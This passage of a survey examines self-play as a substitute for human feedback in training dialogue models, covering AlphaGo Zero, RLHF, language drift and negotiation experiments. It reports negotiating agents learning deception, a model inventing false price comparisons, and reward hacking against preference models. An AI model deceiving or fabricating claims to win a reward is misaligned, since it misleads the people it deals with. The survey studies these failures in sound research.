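# Self-play for language models: can a game replace human feedback in training dialogue?

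## What self-play requires and what conversation lacks

In self-play, a program learns from interactions with copies or earlier versions of itself. This method produced Go and chess programs far stronger than any person, some of which were trained without any human games. Developers taught language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to converse by training them first on a huge body of human writing and then on human feedback, meaning people's ratings or comparisons of the models' output. Collecting this feedback is slow and expensive, and people can reward only what they can recognise as good. Researchers have therefore tried to let language models improve by talking to each other, as Go programs do by playing each other. The main obstacle is that conversation has no rules for deciding whether it went well, whereas the rules of Go determine who won.

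### How self-play trains a Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board, and the rules determine who controls more of it at the end. The neural network in DeepMind's program AlphaGo first learned to predict experts' moves from recorded human games, then improved by playing against itself. In March 2016, a version of the program beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. In October 2017, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues introduced AlphaGo Zero in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*. The new program used no human games and started with only the rules.

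Its training ran as a loop. A single network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move, together with an estimate of who will win. At the start the network's settings are random, and so are its moves. Before each move the program also searches: it tries out 1,600 simulated continuations, guided by the network's guesses, and spends more of them on the moves that turn out well. Because the search looks ahead, the move it favours is usually better than the network's first guess. The same network plays both colours until the game ends, and the rules then give a result z, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Training adjusts the network so as to reduce the quantity

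(z − v)² − π · log p

plus a small term that keeps the network's settings from growing too large. Here v is the network's estimate of the result, p its move probabilities and π the probabilities that came out of the search. The first part shrinks as the estimate approaches the real result, the second as the network's first guess approaches the search's choice. The result therefore reaches the moves indirectly. Positions that tend to lead to wins get higher estimates, the search steers towards them, and the network learns to pick the moves that the search picked. The improved network then guides the next round of searches.

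Over three days the program played 4.9 million games against itself. After 36 hours it was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after 72 hours it beat that version 100 games to 0. Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. That network predicted expert moves better than the self-trained program did, but it played worse, and the self-trained program beat it within a day.

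Later that year Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied nearly the same loop to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, scoring a draw as 0. They still had to train their program, AlphaZero, separately for each game. In chess, it overtook the champion program Stockfish after four hours of training and, once fully trained, lost none of 100 games against it.

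A game provides four things needed for training: situations to start from, a partner, a result, and difficulty that rises with skill. Go supplies all four using only computation. Every game starts from an empty board, and play leads to a huge variety of positions. The partner is a copy of the program, and the rules determine the result. The copy improves whenever the program does, so the opponent stays close to the program's own level.

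In dialogue, each of these has to come from somewhere else. For starting situations, developers can collect real users' questions, write scenarios by hand, or have a model invent tasks. A copy of the model can take the other side of the conversation, but a simulated user (a model that plays the human side) has to imitate people who want something, often say it badly, and lose patience and leave. Difficulty also doesn't rise by itself, as it does when two copies of a Go program improve by playing each other, because two copies of a fluent and obliging assistant make the conversation easier. The largest gap is the lack of a result, since a finished conversation has no final position to score.

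### Why a copy is a safe opponent in Go and a risky partner in conversation

One might expect a program that has only ever met itself to collapse against a stranger. In Go it does not, and the explanation lies in the type of game. Go is zero-sum: one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. An equilibrium in such a game is a pair of strategies, x\* for the first player and y\* for the second, from which neither player can profit by departing alone. Write u(x, y) for the first player's payoff. The second player has no better reply to x\* than y\*, and in a zero-sum game the second player's best reply is the one that leaves the first player with the least. So for every other reply y,

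u(x\*, y) ≥ u(x\*, y\*).

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy gets at least the equilibrium payoff on average, however the opponent plays. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to choose among the three moves at random with equal probability, which breaks even on average against any opponent. Drabent points out in *Beyond Zero-Sum* that equilibrium strategies in these games are also interchangeable. If two separately trained programs have arrived at different equilibria, their strategies still form an equilibrium when they play each other.

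Now let both players receive the same payoff. The definition of equilibrium stays as it was, but the partner's best reply is now the one that gives both players the most, and the inequality turns round:

u(x\*, y) ≤ u(x\*, y\*).

The score that self-play leads a program to expect is the least it will get in a competitive game, but the most it will get in a cooperative one, where a partner who does something unexpected can only leave the pair's score unchanged or lower it. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) give an example of each in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. In the competitive game, the program plays safe and expects 3 points, but the human blunders and the program gets 7. In the cooperative game, the program makes the choice that is worth 8 if the human plays along, but the human blunders and both get 1.

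Even in zero-sum games, the guarantee is limited. It applies only to a strategy that has reached equilibrium, and *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) notes that self-play reaches equilibrium only in certain zero-sum games and with enough model capacity and computing. The guarantee is also only against losing, so the strategy may not win by as much as possible. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who earlier built champion poker programs, explained in Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations* (2025) that an unbeatable poker strategy takes less money from a weak player than a human expert would. When Brown turned to Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation and alliances, the approach stopped working, and the program had to model the particular people it was playing with. Brown compared this to joining a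 table where everyone speaks French and it makes sense to speak French too.

Self-play can go wrong when the aim is to be understood. In a British meeting, "let's table the budget" means to discuss it now, but in an American one it means to put it off. Suppose a speaker and listener using this phrase both score 1 if the listener does what the speaker meant, and 0 otherwise.

| | Listener discusses it now | Listener puts it off |
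|---|---|---|
| Speaker means "discuss it now" | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Speaker means "put it off" | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let p be the probability that a model gives the phrase its British sense, whether speaking or listening. Two copies of the model understand each other with probability p² + (1 − p)². The slope of that expression is 4p − 2, which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. Training that follows the slope therefore takes a model that starts at 0.55 to 1, and a model that starts at 0.45 to 0. Both finish with a perfect score against themselves. The model that reaches 1 then fails every time with an American, but its training score doesn't reflect this because the reward doesn't depend on how anyone outside the pair uses the phrase. A language model starts near human usage because it has learned from human text, but this reward does nothing to keep it there. Language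 drift, the gradual departure from language that people use and understand, appeared in early negotiation experiments.

The same thing has happened in games with real people. Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own and share information through a limited number of hints; a perfect score is 25. In *Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) paired a leading self-play program with 20 members of a board game club. The program averaged 23.99 points with a copy of itself but only 9.15 with people, and 85% of the games with people ended early because the pair had made too many mistakes. It still scored 20.99 with programs from separate runs of the same training, so a program that plays well with other programs may still play badly with people. In another pair of separately trained programs, one used a colour hint to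 mean "discard your first card" and the other took it to mean "play your second".

Researchers trained the Hanabi program with a partner for whom the card colours had been shuffled, so that a private code built on particular colours would fail. It then averaged 15.75 points when playing with people. The method works because the program's designers know in advance which relabellings leave the game unchanged, and nobody has such a list for English.

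Carroll and colleagues tried another remedy in a simplified version of the cooking game *Overcooked*, where two players share a kitchen. They recorded about 16 games between people for each kitchen layout, trained a crude imitation of human play on them, and then trained a program to cooperate with that imitation. In most layouts the program played better with real people than programs trained by self-play did, though its advantage was smaller than in simulation. The modest amount of human data was used to build the training partner, not to score the play.

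### Training on human feedback

Developers usually train chatbots without games. Nathan Lambert's open textbook, the RLHF Book, describes the recipe that OpenAI established with InstructGPT in 2022. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward.

First, people supply examples of good answers and the model learns to imitate them, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. Next, the model writes two or more answers to the same question and a person marks which is better. Developers collect many such comparisons and train a second network on them, the preference model, which gives any answer a score r. The standard assumption, which lecture slides from McGill University set out, is that the chance of a person preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

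P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A scores one point higher, the prediction is that people would choose A about 73% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the recorded choices.

In the last stage the chatbot writes answers, the preference model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers call the model in training the policy, because they treat it as a rule for choosing what to say next. Its reward also includes a penalty for straying:

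reward = r(answer) − β · log(probability of the answer now / its probability under the starting model).

The number β sets how strongly training keeps the policy near its starting point. Without a constraint like this, the policy learns to produce answers that the preference model overrates. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

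Two later methods come up often in work on dialogue. DPO (direct preference optimisation, 2023) needs no separate preference model. It trains the policy directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model attempts the same task several times. Training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, so developers don't need an extra network to predict the expected score. Both methods simplify training, but they still need someone or something to judge which answers are better.

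When people have to judge the results, it is hard to collect enough judgements. For InstructGPT, about 40 contractors wrote and ranked answers to tens of thousands of prompts. Meta gathered more than a million comparisons for its Llama 2 models in 2023. Most of these were judgements of a single reply, and whole conversations cost more. Liao and colleagues invited 60 crowd workers to play a negotiation game with their models, paid them an average of $37.50 each, and got 1,175 dialogues. If all 60 took part, each dialogue cost about $1.90. AlphaGo Zero played about 19 games a second for three days, and the same number of conversations at that price would cost over $9 million.

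Human feedback is also limited by what people can judge, and more money would not remove that limit. The method works largely because comparing is easier than writing. Someone who could never write a good poem can often pick the better of two. But a rater who cannot spot a subtle error in a legal argument will reward the argument that reads well. Raters could also reject good work because it is unfamiliar. In Go, AlphaGo Zero ended up preferring corner sequences that professionals had not known, and a panel of professionals comparing positions might well have marked them down.

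One response is to let a model do the comparing. Anthropic introduced one such method, Constitutional AI, in 2022. Developers write a list of principles, and a model criticises and rewrites its own answers to follow them. A judge model (a language model that scores or compares the outputs of another) then chooses between pairs of answers according to a principle from the list, and its choices train the preference model. In the original work, these choices replaced human comparisons about harmfulness but not those about helpfulness. The method makes feedback cheap and plentiful, but it doesn't turn conversation into a game, because a judge model can be wrong about which answer better fits the principles, whereas the final count in Go is correct by definition.

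### One score for many turns

Most attempts to give dialogue something like a game's result use a success label, a single score for how well a whole conversation went. The label might come from the rules of a word game, a judge model or a user's rating. All of these labels raise the problem of credit, because one score can't show which of the many turns made the conversation go well or badly.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, described the usual practice in a November 2025 interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. The model takes perhaps thousands of steps, something grades the outcome, and that one grade becomes the training signal for every step. In a support conversation of twenty turns, for example, the assistant might misread the customer in turn three, notice in turn nine, and solve the problem by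 the end. A good grade would strengthen all twenty turns, including the misreading.

Averaging over many conversations eventually shows which turns helped, but slowly. Suppose a clarifying question in turn three raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%, a large effect for one sentence. We would need around 200 conversations with the question and 200 without it to distinguish that effect from chance with reasonable confidence. At $1.90 per conversation, testing that one question would cost about $760.

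Go has the same problem, since a game can run to hundreds of moves and yields one result. AlphaGo Zero coped partly by playing a very large number of games and partly by keeping a running estimate of who was winning, which researchers call a value function. In the interview with Patel, Sutskever gave the example of losing a piece in chess, where the player knows at once that something went wrong and can learn from it without finishing the game. He expected value functions to make reinforcement learning more efficient for language models too, but held that anything done with them could be done more slowly without them. In dialogue, however, a value function learns to predict the label, so if the label rewards flattery, the value function will find the flattering turns sooner.

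### Could there be an AlphaZero for dialogue?

Andrej Karpathy, another of OpenAI's founders, gave the best-known statement of the difference between the two kinds of training in *RLHF is just barely RL* (August 2024). He imagined training AlphaGo the way developers train chatbots. People would look at pairs of board positions and choose the one they liked better, a network would learn to predict their choices from perhaps 100,000 examples, and the program would then be trained to reach positions that the network scored highly. Karpathy argued that the program would not improve much, because people's preference for a position is a poor stand-in for winning, and because the program would soon find absurd positions that happened to score well. Similarly, a chatbot trained for too long against a preference model may answer a question with "The the the the" and receive an excellent score. Developers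 therefore stop after hundreds or thousands of steps, whereas AlphaGo Zero could keep improving for weeks.

Karpathy added that nobody had yet convincingly shown real reinforcement learning on a language model in an open domain, and asked what an objective reward for telling a joke would be. The first remark is now more dated than the second, because reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mainly mathematics and programming, became standard within months. The RLHF Book now treats it as a separate stage of training. Brown told Latent Space in 2025 that OpenAI's research-report tool, Deep Research, proved that models can also improve where success is hard to define. But Brown's explanation was that people can tell a good report from a mediocre one, so this example still relies on human judgement.

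Sutskever was interested in self-play because text written by people is finite, and self-play offered a way to make models "using compute only, without data", as he told Patel. But he thought the older kind, in which agents compete, was too narrow because it trains negotiation, conflict, strategy and some social skills, and little else. That limitation matters less for dialogue than for general intelligence, since a good deal of conversation consists of those skills. Sutskever also thought that self-play was already in use in other forms, such as debate between models and set-ups where one model earns its reward by finding mistakes in another's work.

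David Silver led the AlphaGo work, and Richard Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that imitating people is reaching its limits and that AI systems should learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions. They object to raters judging an answer before anyone has acted on it, because such raters cannot reward ideas beyond their own understanding. People may still supply the signal if they report what happened, such as whether a cake tasted good, rather than whether the recipe looked right. For conversation, this would mean basing the success label on what happens in the user's life after the chat. Such a label is much harder to dispute, but slower and more expensive to collect.

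Sceptics in online forums often question how self-play could improve a dialogue model. They argue that a Go program can generate everything there is to know about Go, because the rules define every possible game, so computing more games gives it more data. Two language models in conversation collect no data about the world beyond what they already hold. If another model judges them, training rewards whatever that judge overrates, whether or not it is wise. With enough training, an AlphaZero for dialogue would learn to exploit its judge.

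Supporters of self-training usually argue that a model can often recognise a better answer than it first produces, so training on its own best answers improves it. Sceptics accept this but say the gains stop after two or three rounds, when the judge can no longer tell the model's answers apart. Their argument is strong when the judge knows nothing that the model doesn't, but weaker when the label depends on something outside both, such as the rules of a word game, a fact hidden from one of the speakers, or whether a person got what they came for.

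## Negotiating over items: Deal or No Deal

When two people divide a set of items, and each item is worth a set number of points to each of them, a program can score the conversation by adding up the points each person got. This outcome is rule-decided, meaning that the score follows from the game's rules and no person or model has to judge it. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) used such a game at Facebook's AI lab to train agents to negotiate in English. Other researchers have since used nearly the same task, so we can compare the small networks of 2017 with the language models of 2024 and 2026.

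### The game and its first agents

Two players see the same five to seven items (books, hats and balls) and divide them by exchanging written messages. Each player's values for the items are private and total 10 points across all the items. Every item is worth something to at least one player and some are worth something to both, so they can't both score 10. When one player marks the deal as done, each separately enters the division they think they agreed on. If the entries conflict, both score 0. After ten turns the players may give up, in which case both score 0.

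Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between crowd workers, who reached a deal about 80% of the time and averaged 6.0 points. They trained a small network to imitate these dialogues. The network produced fluent English but gave in too easily.

To make it bargain harder, they let one copy of the network learn from negotiations with another copy, which stayed fixed. After each dialogue, every word that the learner had written received the credit

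credit = 0.95^(T − t) · (r − μ),

where r is the learner's score, μ its average score so far, T the length of the dialogue and t the word's position in it. Training made words with positive credit more likely and words with negative credit less likely. A word 20 places before the end gets about 36% as much credit as the last one. This deals with the problem of one score for many turns rather crudely, by assuming that later words mattered more.

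Lewis and colleagues also had the agent plan during the conversation, using a method they called rollouts. The agent drafts 10 possible replies, simulates five continuations of the dialogue for each, and sends the reply with the best average score. The table gives the agent's average score followed by its partner's, counting failed negotiations as 0.

| Agent | Against the imitation model | Against people | Deals reached with people |
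|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Self-play | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Rollouts | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Self-play and rollouts | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Self-play raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the imitation model but lowered it by 0.4 points against people. The agents had learned to repeat the same demand in different words. This worked on a partner that usually gave in, but people often preferred to end without a deal and get nothing. Against people, only the agent that used rollouts without self-play averaged more points than the imitation model. Lewis and colleagues still concluded that pursuing points beats imitation with people too, and the agent that used both self-play and rollouts did outscore its human partners.

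Some agents also asked for items that were worthless to them and later gave them up as a "compromise". Lewis and colleagues described this as deception that the agents had learned by trying to score points, since nobody had programmed it.

The agents' English also got worse. When the researchers let both copies learn, the language diverged from human language, so they kept the partner fixed. They also added an update on human dialogues after every four self-play updates. The agent still became slightly worse at predicting what people write. Its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words it is choosing between, rose from 5.47 to 5.86, though that may partly reflect a different choice of what to say rather than worse English. A clearer fault was that the agent with both methods sometimes opened a message with "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which annoyed people. In the human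 dialogues, messages that opened with "Deal" usually came at the end, so the agent had probably learned that the word makes acceptance more likely.

### Three kinds of language drift

*Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020) distinguished three kinds of drift using a simpler game. A speaker sees two cartoon scenes and describes one, and a listener has to pick the right one. The speaker starts as a captioning model trained on human descriptions, and both agents then learn from the listener's success.

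Structural drift is the loss of grammar and fluency. One speaker described a campsite with "it is camping" and then kept repeating the last word. Semantic drift is a change in what words mean, as when a speaker used "tree" for the ground. In pragmatic drift, the sentence is fluent and true, but the trained listener gets information from it that a person would not. For example, when one speaker wrote "Mike has a hat" and this was true of both scenes, the trained listener still chose the correct scene, though a person could only guess.

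Before any self-play, people who read the captioning model's descriptions picked the right scene 78% of the time. After the speaker was trained on the reward alone, its trained listener picked the right scene 82% of the time, but people did so only 62% of the time. Speakers and listeners that started without any English had the highest success rate with each other, 98%, but people reading their messages did no better than chance.

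Lazaridou and colleagues then isolated pragmatic drift by restricting the speaker to captions that people had written. As they let more parts of the two agents learn from the shared reward, success with the trained listener rose from 88% to 96%, while success with people fell from 92% to 88%. Checking the transcripts for bad English would not have revealed this problem, and the only reliable test was to have a person act as the listener.

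### Ways to keep the language human

Drift is hard to measure in a negotiation because there is no single correct thing to say. *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) therefore used translation. One agent translates a French sentence into English, and another translates that English into German. Both start as trained translators, and the reward is the probability that the second agent assigns to the correct German sentence. After training, the agents passed on the meaning better but in much worse English. The German score on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a reference translation, rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the score for the intermediate English fell from 27.2 to 12.4.

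One remedy is to also reward fluent English, as scored by a language model. This brought the English score back up to 21.6, but a sentence can be fluent and have nothing to do with the original. Lee and colleagues give the example of two agents that use "democracy is a political system" to mean two elephants and a lion. Because the sentences in their experiment were photo captions, they added a reward for English that matched the photo, a method called visual grounding. The English score rose to 23.7 and the German score to 27.9. With a language model trained on captions, the English score reached 26.2, close to where it had started. This kind of grounding only covers things a camera can record, but much of a negotiation is about promises and preferences.

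Another remedy is to alternate self-play with human data, as Lewis and colleagues did. Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interaction Between Supervision and Self-Play in Emergent Communication*, found that the human examples should come first. In a toy game, agents that had learned some words from examples used self-play to work out sensible meanings for the rest. Agents that started with self-play invented a complete code of their own. Later examples corrected only the words they covered, so different words ended up with the same meaning. In a harder game with photographs, most bursts of self-play made the agents worse at human English, but the next round of human examples improved their English by more than self-play had worsened it.

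Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, needed human data only at the start. Their method copies the current model, the student, to make a teacher. The teacher trains briefly on the game with its partner and then writes a set of messages. The student learns to imitate these messages for a limited number of steps and is then copied to make the next teacher. The method uses an idea from research on how languages pass between generations, that a learner with limited exposure picks up regular patterns more easily than irregular ones. In most rounds, the student wrote more natural English than its teacher.

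In the translation game, ordinary training raised the German score by 11.3 points and lowered the English score by 10.2, and some messages contained non-words such as "cfighting". Seeded iterated learning raised the German score by 12.6 points and kept the English score at its original level. Mixing in human data could preserve the English slightly better, but only at a weight that left the German score 3.6 points lower. When Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle partway and returned to ordinary training, the English quickly got worse, so the method had held back the drift without removing its cause.

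Lazaridou and colleagues froze the captioning model, had it write 20 descriptions of a scene, and trained a small separate network to choose the one most likely to help the listener. People then picked the right scene 86% of the time, compared with 78% for the captioning model alone. This reranking works only if one of the 20 descriptions is good, which is less likely when the model hasn't been trained on anything close to the task.

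Meta's Cicero (2022) applied a similar division of labour to Diplomacy, where players exchange private messages before moving at the same time. Cicero used self-play to help plan its moves, with a penalty for departing from those predicted by a model of human players. Training on human feedback uses a similar penalty to keep a chatbot near its starting point. A separate language model, trained to imitate messages from human games, then wrote messages to fit the planned moves. In 40 online games against people, Cicero scored more than twice its opponents' average. Although Diplomacy involves much more complicated negotiation than dividing hats and balls, Cicero still learned its language from people and used self-play only to improve its moves.

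### Self-play with GPT-3.5

Liao and colleagues tried self-play without human examples of the task or any other tie to human usage, although by 2024 it seemed settled that self-play in language needed one or the other. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 the rules of Deal or No Deal and no example dialogues, and trained it only on its own games. In their version, either player can end the discussion by submitting a private list of the items they will take. The other player must then submit a list, and both score 0 unless the two lists add up exactly to the pool.

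They also changed the reward so that the same game could be cooperative or competitive. If the first player gets items they value at X and the second gets items they value at Y, the first player's reward is X + λY and the second's is Y + λX. With λ = 0, each player cares only about their own items, as in the original game, which Liao and colleagues call semi-competitive. With λ = 1, the game is cooperative because both players receive X + Y, and with λ = −1 it is zero-sum.

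Suppose the pool is 2 books, 1 hat and 3 balls. Player A values a book at 1, the hat at 5 and a ball at 1, and player B values them at 2, 0 and 2. If A takes the hat and B takes the rest, X = 5 and Y = 2·2 + 3·2 = 10. The table compares this deal with one in which A also gets two of the balls, and lists A's reward first.

| Deal | X and Y | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A takes the hat | 5 and 10 | 5, 10 | 15, 15 | −5, 5 |
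| A takes the hat and two balls | 7 and 6 | 7, 6 | 13, 13 | 1, −1 |
| No deal | 0 and 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

When λ = 0, A has a reason to hold out for the balls, and both players prefer either deal to none. When λ = 1, both want A to take only the hat, because B values the balls more, and they should tell each other their values. When λ = −1, no division of this pool gives X = Y, so every deal leaves one player with less than the 0 they would get by refusing, and a player who knew both sets of values would never accept such a loss.

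The training method was filtered imitation, which means fine-tuning a model on those of its own conversations that scored well. Each round had four steps:

1. Two copies of the model play 500 games, each seeing only its own values.
2. Each game gives two transcripts, one from each player's side, with that player's reward attached.
3. The program averages the rewards and keeps the transcripts that scored above the average.
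4. The model trains to imitate the transcripts that remain, and the result plays the next round.

Liao and colleagues ran up to ten rounds for each version of the game. Their 1,175 dialogues with crowd workers covered the semi-competitive and cooperative versions.

| Version and partner | Score before | Score after | Deals before | Deals after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-competitive, self-play | 0.4 | 5.8 | 6.8% | 96.4% |
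| Semi-competitive, people | 0.8 | 4.9 | 13.3% | 76.5% |
| Cooperative, self-play | 0.7 | 12.1 | 6.8% | 91.0% |
| Cooperative, people | 4.6 | 11.6 | 32.7% | 64.0% |

These gains are large and, unlike those of 2017, they carried over to games with people. GPT-4, a stronger model that Liao and colleagues tested without training, averaged 4.3 in the semi-competitive version and 8.8 in the cooperative one when it played itself. In the cooperative version, GPT-3.5 started at 4.6 with people and only 0.7 with a copy of itself because people helped it a lot, for example by suggesting what it should propose.

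Serious language drift did not appear. Liao and colleagues suggest that ten rounds may be too few for it, or that a large language model is less prone to it because it has learned from the writing of so many people. The method may also have helped, since filtered imitation, like seeded iterated learning, has the model copy complete messages from a recent version of itself. Semi-competitive dialogues still became shorter and used fewer different words, while cooperative ones grew so long that people sometimes didn't read them to the end, and deals failed as a result.

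The model also became more consistent. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4 to check the transcripts and found that the share of messages with misstated item values, impossible proposals or broken agreements fell from 27% to 6% in the semi-competitive version. Rewarding points doesn't always favour accuracy, since Lewis and colleagues had seen deception emerge in the same game. But GPT-3.5 began by misstating its values and losing deals because of the confusion, so accuracy was the easiest way for it to score more.

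### Did the model learn to bargain?

Liao and colleagues attribute almost all of the improvement to completing more deals, rather than to better strategy. Their figures are consistent with this. Dividing the average score by the share of games that ended in a deal gives the average value of a completed deal. For semi-competitive self-play, this was 0.4 / 0.068, or about 5.9 points, before training and 5.8 / 0.964, or about 6.0 points, afterwards. The model made 14 times as many deals after training, but their average value barely changed.

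The statistical test supports this for games against people but is less clear-cut for self-play. It measures how closely scores rose with the number of training rounds, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. In semi-competitive games against people, the figure was 0.29 across all games but −0.04 across those that ended in a deal. In self-play, leaving out games without a deal lowered it only from 0.44 to 0.34. The copies had therefore improved somewhat at negotiating with each other, but this didn't help them against people.

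The quality of the deals follows the same pattern. A deal is Pareto-optimal if neither player could do better without the other doing worse. Before training, 8.9% of semi-competitive games with people ended in such a deal, compared with 49% afterwards. As a share of completed deals, however, Pareto-optimal deals fell slightly, from 67% to 64%.

Cooperative self-play is a partial exception. The average value of a completed deal rose from about 10.3 points to 13.3, out of a possible average of 15. If deals had kept their original value, a 91% completion rate would have raised the average score only to about 9.4, so roughly a quarter of the gain came from better divisions. The better divisions may not have required much strategy, since Liao and colleagues often saw the models tell each other exactly what every item was worth.

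The filter helps to explain the result. In the first semi-competitive round, about 34 of the 500 games ended in a deal and the average score was 0.4, so any player who got at least one point passed the filter, and the model was learning to finish the game. The threshold was higher in later rounds, but the filter still compared scores from negotiations over different pools with different values. Both players can score 9 without any skill if they want different things, while 6 is an excellent result in other pools. Keeping the highest scores therefore selects partly for easy pools.

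Scores also tended to level off or fall by the tenth round. In the cooperative version with people, they peaked at 11.6 before that and must then have fallen considerably. If 64% of games ended in a deal after ten rounds, and a deal is worth at most 15 points on average, the average score by then can't have been much above 9.6.

A small amount of human data did nearly as well as self-play. When Liao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 300 successful human games from the 2017 collection, it scored 4.8 against people in the semi-competitive version, compared with 4.9 after self-play alone. Adding two rounds of self-play after training on the human games raised the score to 5.7, and a third lowered it to 5.5. Self-play can therefore replace a few hundred human examples of this game when none exist, and it can improve a model already trained on them. All of these scores are below the 6.6 points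 that an average Pareto-optimal deal would give.

### The strictly competitive version

Self-play failed only in the strictly competitive version of the game (λ = −1), even though theory gives it the best guarantee in zero-sum games. The model completed more deals with its own copy over time, but it did not improve significantly against GPT-4 in the 100 games played after each round. In early trials with people, about 95% of games ended without a deal, and Liao and colleagues did not run a full study.

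The model had learned to list the items the other player should receive instead of its own. In the example above, suppose the players agree that A takes the hat and B takes the rest. A then lists 2 books and 3 balls, and B lists the hat. The lists still add up to the pool, so the program accepts the deal and gives each player the items on their own list. When A plays someone who follows the instructions, both players list the 2 books and 3 balls, the lists don't add up, and both score 0. This is the kind of private code that ruined cooperation in Hanabi, but here it developed in a purely competitive game.

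Very few games produced a positive score in this version, so Liao and colleagues also kept games that ended in a valid deal worth 0. Because the model had so few successes to imitate, an odd habit that happened to work could spread through the whole training set. The result is consistent with the theory, which guarantees only against losing, and in this game anyone can avoid losing by refusing every deal. A zero-sum score gives a negotiator little reason to reach an agreement, though it may be a good measure of strength in Go, where someone has to win.

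### Negotiation training in 2026

Newer models hardly need training to finish the game, so recent experiments better test whether an outcome decided by rules can teach bargaining. *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (Hua, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained a small model, Alibaba's 4-billion-parameter Qwen, on Deal or No Deal and five other tasks. It replaced filtered imitation with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that also learns from bad results and limits how much each update changes the model. A second network, the value function, helps identify which turns changed the outcome.

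They also adjusted the reward for the difficulty of each pool. Let z be the player's points divided by 10. Let m be the most that the player could get, on the same scale, from a division that is Pareto-optimal and leaves neither player preferring the other's share. The reward is

r = [σ((z − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)] / [σ((1 − m)/0.2) − σ(−m/0.2)],

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). It runs from 0 for no points to 1 for all 10, and rises most steeply around m. In the earlier example, the best such division for A is the hat and two balls, so m = 0.7. If A settles for the hat alone, the reward is about 0.30, and if A also gets the two balls it is about 0.60. Two extra points double the reward, because they are the difference between a weak deal and a good one in that particular pool.

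On item pools not used in training, the model's score rose from 0.583 to 0.656 on a scale from 0 to 1. Four much larger OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.5, scored between 0.653 and 0.671. Some of the improvement came from reaching a deal more often. The model failed to reach one in 0.5% of games, compared with 4.5% for a version trained only by imitation. If the untrained model failed about as often as the imitation version, the extra deals would explain roughly a third of the gain.

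The rest seems to be better bargaining. The untrained model often opened with a reasonable offer, then conceded too much when the other side refused. In one game it gave up hats and balls worth 5 points each and accepted a single book worth nothing. After training, the model rejected offers more often and held on to the items it valued. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports a larger change in a different negotiation task, where a 30-billion-parameter model progressed from naive bargaining to persuasion and earned more than twice the reward of much larger models, including GPT-5.4. The plateau that Liao and colleagues found was therefore probably a limit of their model and training method, not of outcomes decided by rules in general.

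Neither gain shows that the model would do better with people, because Hua and colleagues report no games against people. The agents of 2017 showed how easily an advantage over a simulated partner can disappear. Hua and colleagues also don't specify the model's training partner in Deal or No Deal, so their result is better evidence for the reward than for self-play.

The model learned skills that were fairly specific to the task. Training on Deal or No Deal raised its score slightly in a similar game about dividing camping supplies, from 0.476 to 0.491, and more in scheduling meetings, from 0.301 to 0.370. But it lowered the model's scores in both tasks that involved haggling over price, though training on one of those tasks greatly raised its score on the other.

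Price haggling also exposed a weakness in the reward. In a task based on Craigslist advertisements, Hua and colleagues first had the model imitate example negotiations, and the share of the buyer's messages that mentioned market prices or similar items for sale rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The model had no information about other prices, so it made up some of these comparisons. The reward depended only on the agreed price, so a false claim that lowered the price received the same reward as a true one.

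## Early chatbots that talked to each other, and the test of passing for human

Small talk has no items to divide and no deal to reach, so researchers who tried self-play on open-ended chat had to decide how to score it themselves. Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, started with a small network that had learned to reply by imitating film subtitles. It answered almost anything with "I don't know", which is common in the subtitles and fits nearly every question. When two copies talked to each other, they soon got stuck in loops, such as repeating "See you later" endlessly.

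### Hand-written scores

To break these habits, Li and colleagues let two copies converse and scored every reply with three formulas. In each formula, a is the new reply and p is a probability according to the original imitation network. One formula rewards replies that are easy to answer:

r₁ = −(1/8) · Σ (1/Nₛ) · log p(s | a).

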